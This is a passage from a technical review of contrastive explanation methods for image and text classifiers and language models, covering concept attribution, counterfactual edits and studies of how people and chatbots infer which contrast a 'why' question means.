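Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the separate heatmaps did not help. The result for the two-stage method is impressive, but the task favours heatmaps that highlight evidence people expect. In one photo, the heatmap for "ambulance" rather than "police van" highlighted a red cross, which anyone could match to the right label. If the network had told the vans apart by the street behind them, the students would have had to guess even with an accurate heatmap.

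### Concepts instead of pixels

A heatmap can show that a dog's back mattered without showing whether its colour, texture or outline did. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) therefore divides the margin among *concepts*, visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network.

They start from the network's penultimate layer, which represents an image as a long list of numbers called an activation. They stack the activations for one label's images as the rows of a table A, and then approximate it as

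A ≈ UW<sup>T</sup>, with no negative numbers in U or W

W holds ten patterns, and U records how much of each pattern every image contains. The patterns have no names, so someone has to work out what "concept 2" is by looking at the pieces of photos that contain a lot of it.

For a new photo, let u<sub>i</sub> be the amount of concept *i*. The margin of label *a* over label *b* is

M<sub>a,b</sub> = z<sub>a</sub> − z<sub>b</sub>

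Rebuilding the activation from the ten concepts gives an approximate margin, M̂<sub>a,b</sub>(u), which depends only on the ten amounts. The method divides this margin using *integrated gradients*, which raises all the amounts together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each concept along the way:

CCI<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂M̂<sub>a,b</sub>(αu) / ∂u<sub>i</sub>] dα

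A positive score means the concept favours *a* over *b*, and a negative score means it favours *b* over *a*. The ten scores add up to the approximate margin for the photo minus the approximate margin with no concepts present. If each logit is a weighted sum of the concepts, the derivative is constant, and each score is the amount of the concept times what one unit of it adds to the margin.

Each score also splits into two parts, CCI<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> + Q<sub>i</sub>. P<sub>i</sub> is what the concept adds to the fact's logit, and Q<sub>i</sub> is what it subtracts from the foil's. In the invented figures for "crow" and "magpie", the beak has a P of 3.0 and a Q of −2.9, so it is shared evidence. The plumage has a P of 1.0 and a Q of 1.0, so it supports the fact and counts against the foil.

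Visser and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with ten concepts for each label. One example compares "beagle" with "English foxhound", two hounds that the network often confuses. Concept 9 was important for "beagle" in general but much less important for this comparison. Concept 2 had a strongly negative score, meaning it favoured "foxhound", although the algorithm had extracted it from beagle images. An ordinary ranking of concepts for "beagle" would not show this.

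Several of the important concepts had large effects on both logits that partly cancelled out. These concepts probably correspond to features that most hounds share. With beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, several concepts raised the beagle logit while barely raising the ridgeback logit or slightly lowering it. The network therefore had more evidence for telling these two breeds apart, which may explain why it confuses them less often.

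To test the scores, the researchers removed concepts and measured the margin again. They subtracted from the activation **a** the part that lies in the concept's direction:

**a** − ⟨**a**, ŵ⟩ŵ

Here ŵ is the concept's pattern scaled to length 1, and ⟨**a**, ŵ⟩ measures how far the activation extends in that direction. This avoids rebuilding the activation from the ten concepts, which loses information.

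Across 202 pairs of labels, removing the two concepts with the strongest contrastive scores moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking also did better than the ordinary ranking for the fact's label, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. That makes sense, because a concept that strongly favours "beagle" over "foxhound" is often important for "beagle" anyway, so it can also rank high in the ordinary ranking for "beagle". That ranking doesn't measure which concepts favour "foxhound".

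Another test asked whether the top two concepts affect only the choice between the two labels or also a broader one, such as the choice between dogs and everything else. The researchers calculated

specificity = Δ<sub>pair</sub> / (Δ<sub>pair</sub> + Δ<sub>group</sub>)

where each Δ is the size of the change in a margin after the concepts are gone. (The full formula has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) A value of 0.5 means that both margins changed equally. For "beagle" and "foxhound", specificity was low when the broader group was dogs or carnivores, so removing the most contrastive concepts also removed much of what made the image look like a dog. Specificity tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the fact, and this held across tests of 12 labels from different parts of ImageNet. For very similar labels, then, even the best concepts on the list may not isolate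 the difference.

Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of the scores, because ten concepts can't reproduce an activation perfectly. The order and signs were more dependable. Each label also has its own set of concepts, so there is no common list for comparing all the labels. If a pattern that only foxhounds have is missing from the beagle concepts, it can't be part of the answer. Visser and colleagues tested one network, without users, and compared their ranking with random and ordinary rankings but not with other contrastive methods.

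### One word against another

The same subtraction works for text. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a program that guesses people's professions from short biographies. One biography mentions a medical centre and oral and maxillofacial surgery. The medical centre may help explain why the program chose "dentist" rather than "accountant", but it doesn't help explain why the program chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

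The program turns a text into a list of numbers, **h**, and multiplies it by a set of weights for each label to get the logits. The margin is therefore **u** · **h**, where **u** is the fact's weights minus the foil's. Any part of **h** at right angles to **u** adds the same amount to both logits. Jacovi and colleagues discard that part and keep only

(**uu**<sup>T</sup> / **u**<sup>T</sup>**u**) **h**

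They then hide a word, or remove the traces of a concept such as gender, and measure how much this lowers

p<sub>fact</sub> / (p<sub>fact</sub> + p<sub>foil</sub>)

This share depends only on the margin M, since it equals 1 / (1 + e<sup>−M</sup>). To check the method, the researchers planted words in the training texts so that each word separated particular labels. The method identified the planted words and the foils each one counted against. Few of the image tests had a known right answer like this.

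In the test on biographies, the program covered 27 professions, and Jacovi and colleagues looked for the pairs in which gender made the most difference. Removing gender lowered the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 0.80, on a scale where the largest possible fall is 1. The next largest effect, for "professor" against "teacher", was 0.23. In the data, 9 per cent of the paralegals were men, compared with 62 per cent of the attorneys. When the researchers hid only names and pronouns, the share of "paralegal" fell by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" but by less than 0.1 points against "surgeon". An auditor who compared "paralegal" only with "surgeon" could easily have concluded that the program didn't use gender for paralegals.

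They found a similar pattern in a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers already knew that such programs use shared words as a shortcut. Removing the information about shared words lowered the share of "follows" by 0.43 against "neither" but by less than 0.01 against "contradicts".

The method handles one foil at a time. It also removes only information that a weighted sum could detect. If removing gender has no effect, the program may therefore still have used gender in an earlier layer.

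A language model has many more foils than a classifier, because it chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, in this case "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" have that ending too. The contrastive attribution pointed to "dog" when the foil was "crying" and to "stop" when the foil was "walking".

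One of their methods multiplies the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores by the numbers that represent each input word, x<sub>i</sub>:

S<sub>i</sub> = ∇<sub>x<sub>i</sub></sub>[q(fact) − q(foil)] · x<sub>i</sub>

Another method erases each word in turn and measures how the same difference changes. This measures each word's effect directly, but the model has to run again for every word.

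Yin and Neubig tested these methods on sentences in which grammar shows what the evidence ought to be. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 such patterns, the contrastive attributions generally gave more credit to the right word, while the ordinary ones didn't always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. The test assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word, which is likely, but not certain, when the model gets the grammar right.

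In one experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. The explanation methods appeared at random, and the students gave 4,000 answers in all.

| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Ordinary gradient × input | 64.0% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% |
| Ordinary erasure | 63.1% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% |

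Naming the foil added about one and a half percentage points with either method. The researchers report that these small gains are statistically significant. When GPT-2's preferred word was wrong, the students scored 52 per cent even with contrastive explanations, little better than chance.

Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by the evidence that separated them from a given word. When the word was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". A tool could explain why a model chose a word over a group like this, much as the two-stage method for images contrasts one cluster of labels with another.

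Most of these examples are short sentences. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) applies the approach to mistakes that small language models make on standard tests. The researchers looked for the first wrong token in an answer and a better alternative, then gave each input word a share of the difference between the two tokens' scores.

Suitable pairs were difficult to find. The researchers used four language models to suggest where each answer had gone wrong, and people checked the suggestions made by at least two of them. Substituting the alternative token had to put the answer back on a correct path. The margin also had to be above 1, meaning that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

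| Test | What it measures | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with many steps | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 200 of the 926 failures passed. Some of the others may have had a good alternative that the model was too weak to follow up. But many mistakes build up over several steps, so they have no single token to treat as the fact or single alternative to treat as the foil.

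The method was often informative when there was a usable pair. One prompt asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma, whereas it clearly did in a larger model from the same family. On average, hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to change the model's choice, which is good evidence that the scores identified real influences.

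Tan and colleagues could see what had gone wrong from the input scores alone for most of the usable failures in IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the model's layers. In one, the model had to continue the value of 1.0175<sup>20</sup> after "1.4" and preferred "0" to the correct "1". The attribution can divide this preference among the words of the problem, but the mistake is in the arithmetic. The researchers judged the results by hand, and their models, with at most 8 billion parameters, were far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

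A language model's earlier words further complicate attribution because they are part of the input for the next word. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from the English word "black". In an experiment with 120 questions, the words the model had already written received 29 per cent of the attribution, and the question received 25 per cent.

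Nguyen warns against concluding from such figures that the prompt hardly mattered. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and an attribution assigns most of the score to the summary so far. The words in the summary may still have come from a misleading passage in the document. To find that passage, the user has to keep the summary fixed and divide the score among the document's words only. Choosing which words share the score is, in van Fraassen's terms, choosing a relevance relation, and the user has to do this even after naming the foil.

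## Tests on classifiers that alter the image until the label changes

An attribution of the margin shows which parts of a photo favour "crow" over "magpie", but not what would have to change for the network to choose "magpie". A second family of methods searches for such a change. The result, called a counterfactual explanation, states how the input would have to differ for the output to change, such as "if this bird had white wing patches, the label would be 'magpie'".

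If the change produces the foil and includes nothing unnecessary, it also answers "why crow rather than magpie?", because it lists what the photo lacked. But a counterfactual explanation doesn't always answer the contrastive question, since the change can produce a label nobody asked about. A contrastive answer can also be true without describing a change large enough to alter the label, as with the wings of Miller's bee. And comparing two real photos doesn't require an imaginary one.

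### A definition without a foil

Computer scientists who explain classifiers with formal logic have their own definition of a contrastive explanation. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, take it from work that Alexey Ignatiev and others published in 2020. Let v be the input, k its label, and M(x) the label that the classifier gives to any input x. A set of features S is large enough if there is some input x such that:

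- x<sub>j</sub> = v<sub>j</sub> for every feature j outside S; and
- M(x) ≠ k.

A set of features S is a *contrastive explanation* if changing only the features in S can alter the label and no smaller subset of S has this property. Its counterpart, an *abductive explanation*, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label as long as they keep their values, whatever values the other features take.

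*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) introduces the same definition as an answer to "why did this happen, and not that?" But the formula doesn't specify which label "that" is, since any label other than k satisfies it. Miller's table of arthropods shows how much this matters for an image labelled "bee".

| Required new label | Minimal sets of features whose change is enough |
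|---|---|
| Anything but "bee" | any one of the five features |
| "Fly" | stinger and wings together |
| "Beetle" | stinger, number of eyes and wings together |
| "Spider" | all five features together |

As before, changing any one feature makes the label "unknown". The logician's explanations of "bee" therefore include the six legs, which don't answer "why not 'fly'?" Ignoring "unknown" doesn't help much, because the only minimal set would then be the stinger and the wings, and someone who asked about spiders would get the answer for flies. To answer "why not Q?", the condition M(x) ≠ k must become M(x) = Q. The two conditions are equivalent only when the classifier has two labels, like the one for wolves and huskies.

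### Two methods from 2018

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed the idea of a *pertinent negative* from medicine, where the absence of a symptom can help settle a diagnosis. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because the patient has no chills or sputum. For an image, a pertinent negative is a minimal set of marks that would change the label if added. In one handwritten 3, it was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have changed the label to "5". The method also looks for a *pertinent positive*, a minimal part of the image that gets the same label on its own.

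To find a pertinent negative, the program searches for the change δ to the image x<sub>0</sub> that minimises

c · f(x<sub>0</sub>, δ) + β‖δ‖<sub>1</sub> + ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + γ‖x<sub>0</sub> + δ − AE(x<sub>0</sub> + δ)‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

where c, β and γ are weights. The second and third terms keep the change small, by adding up the sizes of the changes to the pixels and the squares of those sizes. The last term keeps the image realistic in a way explained below. The first term deals with the label. If s<sub>i</sub> is the score of label *i* after the change and *t* is the original label, then

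f = max{s<sub>t</sub> − max<sub>i≠t</sub> s<sub>i</sub>, −κ}

This term falls until some other label's score exceeds the original label's by κ. The inner maximum is taken over all the other labels, so the foil is "any other label", and the search tends to end at whichever one is easiest to reach.

Dhurandhar and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to distinguish an input from the "closest" class. But someone who asks why the 3 was not an 8 needs to know about the gaps on its left side, not about a line at the top. The opposite question, "why 8 rather than 3?", may have no pertinent negative, because the method only adds marks and an 8 has to lose some to become a 3.

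By contrast, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, started from a named foil. One could rank the features that matter for each label and compare the two lists, but they point out that a feature can have the same rank in both and still count in different ways. Their method trains a small decision tree instead:

1. Collect or generate other cases and record the classifier's label for each.
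2. Train a tree to separate the foil from everything else, giving more weight to cases that resemble the one in question.
3. Find the end point of the tree that the case reaches, and the nearest end point that stands for the foil.
4. Report the tests that separate the two.

When a user asks why a flower was labelled "setosa" and not "versicolor", the program gives petal width and sepal width as the reasons, with the cut-offs on request. Because the tree is trained on the foil, which is B in "why A and not B?", swapping A and B in the question may not simply reverse the answer.

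Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on tabular data on irises, diabetes and heart disease, using four kinds of classifier on each dataset. The explanations contained 1.33 tests on average. The trees matched the classifiers with an average F<sub>1</sub> score of 0.93. This score penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. For three of the four diabetes classifiers, the method sometimes found no difference to report.

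These figures are good, but the tree is only a stand-in for the classifier. The researchers didn't check whether the classifier itself would give the foil after the reported changes. They always used the second most likely label as the foil, though they acknowledged that a user might have another in mind. They didn't test images, where a rule about a single pixel's value would probably mean little to anyone.

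### Swapping parts of bird photos

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that replaces parts of a photo with parts of a second photo, the *distractor*, which the network labels with the foil. The program searches for the fewest replacements that change the network's label for the first photo to the foil.

In one example, the network labels a bird "crested auklet" and the foil is "red-faced cormorant". An ordinary attribution might highlight the auklet's crown, slender neck and coloured beak, but the cormorant shares many of them. The region swap selects the beak in both photos.

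The swaps take place inside the network, where a later layer represents each photo as a grid of cells, with a list of numbers in each cell. If f(I) is the grid for the first photo and f(I′) the grid for the distractor, the edited grid is

f(I\*) = (1 − **a**) ∘ f(I) + **a** ∘ P f(I′)

The list **a** has a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the list. P rearranges the distractor's cells, so that a beak on the left of one photo can replace a beak on the right of the other. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible.

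Trying every combination of swaps would take too long, so the program makes the single swap that raises the foil's probability most, then repeats the search until the label changes. A 16 by 16 grid has 256 cells, which gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible single swaps. A faster version, which replaces the full search with gradients, reached the same solution for about 80 per cent of the bird photos.

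The network processes only an edited grid, never an edited photo from the beginning. Each cell also reflects some of its surroundings, so a box drawn on the photo shows only roughly where the evidence was. The answer also depends on the distractor, so using another cormorant photo might highlight a different part of the bird.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could teach people to tell bird species apart. People trained with counterfactual explanations as well as example photos did better on a later bird classification test than people trained with the photos alone.

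This result suggests that the highlighted parts really do differ between the species. But if a network relied on the background, an accurate explanation would highlight the background and teach people the wrong thing. The test is therefore good evidence that these explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that they accurately describe the network.

Finding a foil is easier in teaching, because a learner's wrong answer supplies one. *SCOUT* (2020), which introduced one of the methods in the students' heatmap test described earlier, makes this point. If a learner answers "B", an explanation of why the label is not B directly addresses the mistake. The user of this method chooses the foil, and the comparison needs only a random photo with that label.

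*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes a successor to the region swaps that replaces a part only with the same part of another bird and uses several distractors. On three collections of photos, it matched parts 27 per cent more consistently than a competing method and ran about ten times faster. The same-part rule gives a practical meaning to the "corresponding event" in Lipton's difference condition, since a beak corresponds to a beak. But the rule depends on the network comparing birds part by part. If swapping a beak for a bare branch would have changed the label most easily, the explanation would not show this.

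### Changes that nobody can see

Goyal and colleagues rejected the simpler method of changing the pixels directly because it was unlikely to give interpretable results. This is mostly because many tiny changes can add up to a different label. Suppose "crow" leads "magpie" by a margin of 2, and changing one colour value by one step out of 255 moves the margin by 0.00002 on average. If all 150,528 values in a photo 224 pixels square move one step in the direction that favours "magpie", the margin falls by about 3 and the label changes, although nobody could see the difference between the two photos.

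Researchers call an input altered in this way an *adversarial example*. The corresponding counterfactual is true, and the altered input satisfies M(x) = Q, but the change doesn't involve anything a person would recognise as a feature of the bird. It therefore fails van Fraassen's relevance relation for anyone who wants a visible reason.

Methods therefore limit the changes they allow. Region swaps use parts of real photos. Dhurandhar and colleagues use an *autoencoder* (AE in their formula), a network trained to compress images into a short code and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of image less accurately, so the difference between an image and its rebuilt version measures how unfamiliar the image is. They left this term out for brain scans, because they had too few to train an autoencoder, and for a set of company invoices, because they thought any combination of values was reasonable.

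Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use a *generator*, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. They find the list that reproduces the user's image, then look for the nearest list that meets two conditions:

- the fact and the foil are equally likely; and
- every other label is less likely than both.

The explanation is the difference between the original image and the altered one. For a handwritten 4, the answer to "why not 9?" was that the top was open.

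The second condition was essential because, without it, the search typically found an image for which the fact and the foil were equally likely but a third label was more likely than either. Naming a foil therefore does not by itself keep the search from ending at another label.

Feghahati and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer. They added a small grey square to the top left of every 8 in the training images. The network trained on these images recognised only 5 per cent of ordinary 8s, but it classified 77 per cent of the other digits as 8 when they had the square. For the question "why not 8?", the method showed that the square was missing, which LIME, Grad-CAM and a third method did not make clear.

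Their evidence is weaker for the best-known kind of case, a surprise found in a real network. They trained a classifier on photos of faces labelled "blonde female", "dark-haired female" and "dark-haired male". When they asked why a woman was labelled "dark-haired" rather than "blonde", the method highlighted her eyes. Lightening the eyes by hand did make "blonde" more likely, but the probability of the original label stayed above 90 per cent in their plots. Eye colour clearly affected the network's output, but the claim that the network had learned eye colour and not hair colour goes too far.

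They are more careful about what a single explanation can establish. If the change looks wrong to a person, it reveals a problem with the classifier. If it looks sensible, other, less sensible changes may still alter the label. Using a generator adds to this problem, because it can't show that a network responds to patterns outside the range of images the generator produces. The method also suits only labels whose images look alike. Feghahati and colleagues did not try ImageNet, where turning a chair into a dog would mean changing the whole picture.

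### Covering pixels

Kelly and Chockler change a photo by covering pixels, which in their tests means setting them to zero. A set of pixels is *sufficient* if the network still gives the original label when everything else is covered. It is *necessary* if covering it changes the label. A *complete* set is both. All three kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set meets the same condition.

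Finding exact sets would take too long, so their program approximates them. It ranks the pixels by estimated influence, then goes down the list, adding each pixel to a blank picture and covering the same pixel in a copy of the photo. It stops when the classifier gives the first picture the photo's original label and no longer gives that label to the second. The program can also require a minimum confidence in the label.

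The tests covered three networks and three collections of photos, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. On average, about 4 per cent of an image was enough for a network to give the original label. A complete set of pixels that also reproduced the network's original confidence took about 53 per cent of the image.

The program doesn't choose the label that appears when it covers a complete set. These are some of the results:

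| Original label | Label after covering the complete set |
|---|---|
| Colobus monkey | Guenon (another monkey) |
| Ladybug | Leaf beetle |
| Washbasin | Toilet seat |
| Ox (a mistake) | Moped |

The first happens to answer a sensible question, because it suggests that the network's choice of "colobus" rather than "guenon" depended on the muzzle. The new label was usually fairly close to the old one in ImageNet's hierarchy. But hardly anyone would ask why a picture got "ox" rather than "moped", and someone with a different foil in mind would learn little from either answer. Covering pixels can also only remove evidence for the fact, so it can't show what would have to be added to the photo, which is the opposite of the limitation of pertinent negatives.

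The classifier needed only a small set of pixels from the ladybug photo to label it "ladybug", but uncovering at most 20 more changed the label to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photo visible, the label was "ladybug" again. Revealing more pixels can therefore change a label that fewer pixels were enough to produce. This may have little to do with ladybugs, because a mostly blank picture is unlike an ordinary photo.

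### Erasing concepts

Canizales and colleagues apply the logician's definition to concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" instead of pixels. They use CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space of numbers. Averaging its representations of several captions that mention a harbour gives a direction for "harbour". A linear formula translates between CLIP's representations and the classifier's internal ones, so the researchers can erase a concept from an image's representation and see whether the label changes.

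Concepts overlap, so removing everything in the direction of "boat" would also remove some of "sea". One of the three erasure procedures corrects for this:

**r** = **z** − CG<sup>+</sup>(C<sup>T</sup>**z** − **t**)

Here **z** is the original representation and **r** is the edited one. The columns of C are the concept directions, and G<sup>+</sup> is the pseudo-inverse of C<sup>T</sup>C, which exists even when C<sup>T</sup>C has no inverse. The list **t** gives how much of each concept should remain, which is zero for erased concepts and the original amount for the others.

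With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many sets to test them all. The researchers reduce the work by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original label. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example violates this assumption for pixels, but Canizales and colleagues report evidence that it holds for concepts in their models.

They tested five classifiers on photos of animals and objects and on satellite images. They looked for explanations that recur across a group of images, such as all the trucks that a network failed to recognise, rather than explaining one image at a time. A group could have hundreds or thousands of different explanations, but in the four groups they analysed most closely, five explanations were enough to cover every image under at least one of the erasure procedures. Explanations of one or two concepts usually applied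 to more images than longer explanations did.

Many of the concepts made sense, but not all. The combination "smoke", "rat" and "duck" was among the most common explanations for satellite images of water that one classifier mistook for forest. This could reflect a flaw in the classifier, or one in the concept directions, because erasing one concept can in practice disturb others.

When a network mistakes a lake for a forest, the obvious question is "why forest rather than lake?" The definition only requires the label to stop being "forest", so erasing a concept might change it to "river". The foil has to be part of the search from the start, because keeping only the sets that lead to "lake" would not fully solve this. The simplest of the three search programs never extends a set that already changes the label. In the arthropod example, it would stop at the stinger, since erasing that alone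 changes "bee" to "unknown", and would never try erasing the stinger and wings together, which gives "fly".

### Comparing an image with its nearest foil

In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), Schmid, Finzel and Kaidashova compare an image with one from a named foil class instead of altering it until its label changes. They adapted a network to separate teapots from vases, using 1,258 images. To explain why an image was labelled "teapot", their program finds the vase image that the network represents most similarly. It treats 512 internal units as concepts and scores how relevant each was to each image's label. The explanation lists the concepts that appear for only one of the two images.

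Strictly, this answers an O-contrast, "why did this image get 'teapot' when that one got 'vase'?" As with the two cities and their sewers, an observed difference between the images may not explain why their labels differ. Schmid and colleagues did not remove the listed concepts to see whether the classifier would then label the teapot a "vase".

They measured the length of the explanations instead. They ranked the concepts by relevance and divided them into four groups, each with a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the strongest group, then 40, 78 and 100 in the others. They conclude that highly relevant concepts give shorter explanations, but the grouping largely guarantees this result, because it takes more weak concepts than strong ones to make up a quarter of the relevance.

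Even 17 concepts is a long answer. Schmid and colleagues themselves suggest that "spout" might be enough to explain "teapot rather than vase".

They also tested whether slightly altering the images changed the length of the explanations. Turning an image upside down changed the length significantly only in the weakest group, while turning it by 10 degrees did so in three of the four groups. Visual noise affected all four, but they describe the explanations as shorter in the results section and longer in the discussion.

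### Measuring whether explanations differ between labels

A tool does not answer a contrastive question if it gives the same explanation for every foil. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures of explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups, including "output contrastivity", for which five publications proposed measures. A simple measure of this kind would compute one heatmap for "crow" and another for "magpie" and measure how little they overlap.

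Dembinsky and colleagues list output contrastivity under plausibility, which concerns whether explanations match what people expect, rather than fidelity, which concerns whether they reflect how the model works. That seems right, because two random heatmaps would overlap very little and score well. Accurate heatmaps can also score badly. In the invented classifier from the previous section, the beak raises both logits by almost the same amount, so accurate maps for both should highlight it. Maps that don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a logit would also look alike for the plumage, even though it is the main difference between the labels.

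Altering the input is a better check. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications with measures based on changing the parts of the input that an explanation picks out and recording the effect on the output. They list these measures under fidelity. A test of why a classifier chose "crow" rather than "magpie" has to record whether the probability of "crow" falls, whether "magpie" becomes more likely relative to "crow", and whether a third label has overtaken both. Wang and Wang's blurring test made the relative comparison for the two most likely labels.

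## Experiments with people and language models

In the tests on classifiers, a researcher, a user or a fixed rule always chose the foil. In conversation, people usually leave the foil out of their questions, and whoever answers has to guess which contrast they meant. Psychologists have begun to study how people do this. Other experiments have tested whether an explanation helps people more when it names the contrast.

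### Guessing the contrast

Suppose only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" Like the question about Elizabeth and the door, this one has at least three foils. Frank might have opened the window, Sally might have left it shut, or she might have turned on the air conditioning.

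Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, used this scenario and four others to find out which foil people infer. They wrote three versions of each, changing details such as who wanted cooler air, and recruited 200 paid participants in the United States through the website Prolific. They split the participants into four groups of about 50. Everyone read all 15 versions, but each group answered a different question about the same three alternatives.

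| Group | Question | Correlation with the foil people heard |
|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | What did the questioner mean? | – |
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | 0.58 |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

The prior-expectation group answered without learning that Sally had opened the window. The foil-selection group chose among full versions of the question, such as "Why did Sally instead of Frank open the window?", and had to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did.

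The fifteen versions had three alternatives each, 45 in total. For each alternative, Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentage of people who took it to be the foil with the percentage who chose it in each of the other groups. The hindsight answers alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in how often people took an alternative to be the foil, compared with 37 per cent for closeness and 33 per cent for prior expectation. All three together accounted for only slightly more, 72 per cent.

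The window scenario suggests why hindsight differs from prior expectation. Before anything happens, Frank seems the most likely person to act, because he wants cooler air. Once we learn that Sally opened the window, we may infer that she was hot too, or that she wanted to do Frank a favour. It is then less puzzling that Sally acted, but odd that she chose the window when the air conditioning would have worked better. The most likely contrast in the question therefore becomes "rather than turning on the air conditioning".

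Miller had described the foil as what the asker expected, which makes it a "window" into what that person doesn't know. The experiment refines this account, because listeners seem to work out what would have been natural to expect given the outcome, which may not be what anyone expected beforehand. For example, a warden who points a camera at a lake may expect a duck, but if the photo shows a black bird and the label is "crow", her "why crow?" probably means "why crow rather than raven?"

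The evidence for hindsight over prior expectation is good, but the two sets of answers correlated at 0.86, so their effects are hard to separate. When Besch and Gerstenberg put all three measures into one model, the effect of prior expectation turned negative, which they attribute to the overlap. The percentages for the three alternatives in a scenario also have to add up to 100, so the 45 figures are not independent. The researchers therefore also tested how well each measure predicted individual people's choices. Hindsight again did best. Compared with giving each alternative an equal chance, closeness did better and prior expectation did worse.

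Some of the 0.82 for hindsight may also come from similar wording. The hindsight group had to say what could have happened "instead", and the foil-selection group read questions built around the same word.

Besch and Gerstenberg supplied the three alternatives, so they couldn't observe which foils people would have thought of on their own. Participants read the questions, so they couldn't hear which word was stressed, and stressing "Sally" more or less identifies the foil. All the scenarios were about what people did, not the output of a program.

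### Four language models on the same scenarios

People increasingly ask chatbots shortened questions, so chatbots have to guess the foil too. Besch and Gerstenberg therefore gave four language models the same 15 versions, with the same four questions and alternatives. They ran each model 50 times on each question, with some randomness in its output, and limited its answer to a single letter, A, B or C. The models had no record of their earlier answers.

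| Model | Most common human foil matched, out of 15 | Most common human hindsight answer matched, out of 15 | Cross-entropy with people's foil choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 11 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 11 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 4 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 6 | 2.63 |

Picking letters at random would match the most common human choice about 5 times in 15. The two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, were therefore close to chance, while Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.2 were well above it.

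The last column takes account of how divided people were. If a share h<sub>i</sub> of people chose alternative *i* and the model chose it with probability m<sub>i</sub>, the cross-entropy is

−Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub> ln m<sub>i</sub>

A model scores badly if it almost never gives an answer that many people gave. Lower scores are better, and comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.86. All four models, even the two larger ones, did worse than ln 3, or about 1.10, which is what a program would score by giving each of the three alternatives a probability of one third, whatever people had chosen. This is probably because the models almost always gave the same letter across the 50 runs of a scenario, including scenarios on which people disagreed.

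So a chatbot built on Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-5.2 might often guess the most popular foil, but it would seldom detect that a large minority of people meant a different one. That may be the more serious fault in an explanation tool, because a tool that could detect an ambiguous question could ask the user which contrast they meant.

Besch and Gerstenberg also checked whether each model's choice of foil matched its own answers about what could have happened instead. Those answers accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in foil choices for GPT-5.2 and 31 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, about half the human figure. The figure was 16 per cent for Mistral-7B, and there was no clear relation for Qwen2.5-7B. No measure predicted any of the four models' individual choices better than assigning each foil an equal chance. The researchers conclude that the models' foil choices are not reliably tied to their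 judgments of what could have happened, and that people who use chatbots may need to state the foil.

These results apply only to the four models tested, the newest of which, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest allowing written reasoning in future work, which could change the results considerably.

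### What context does to an explanation

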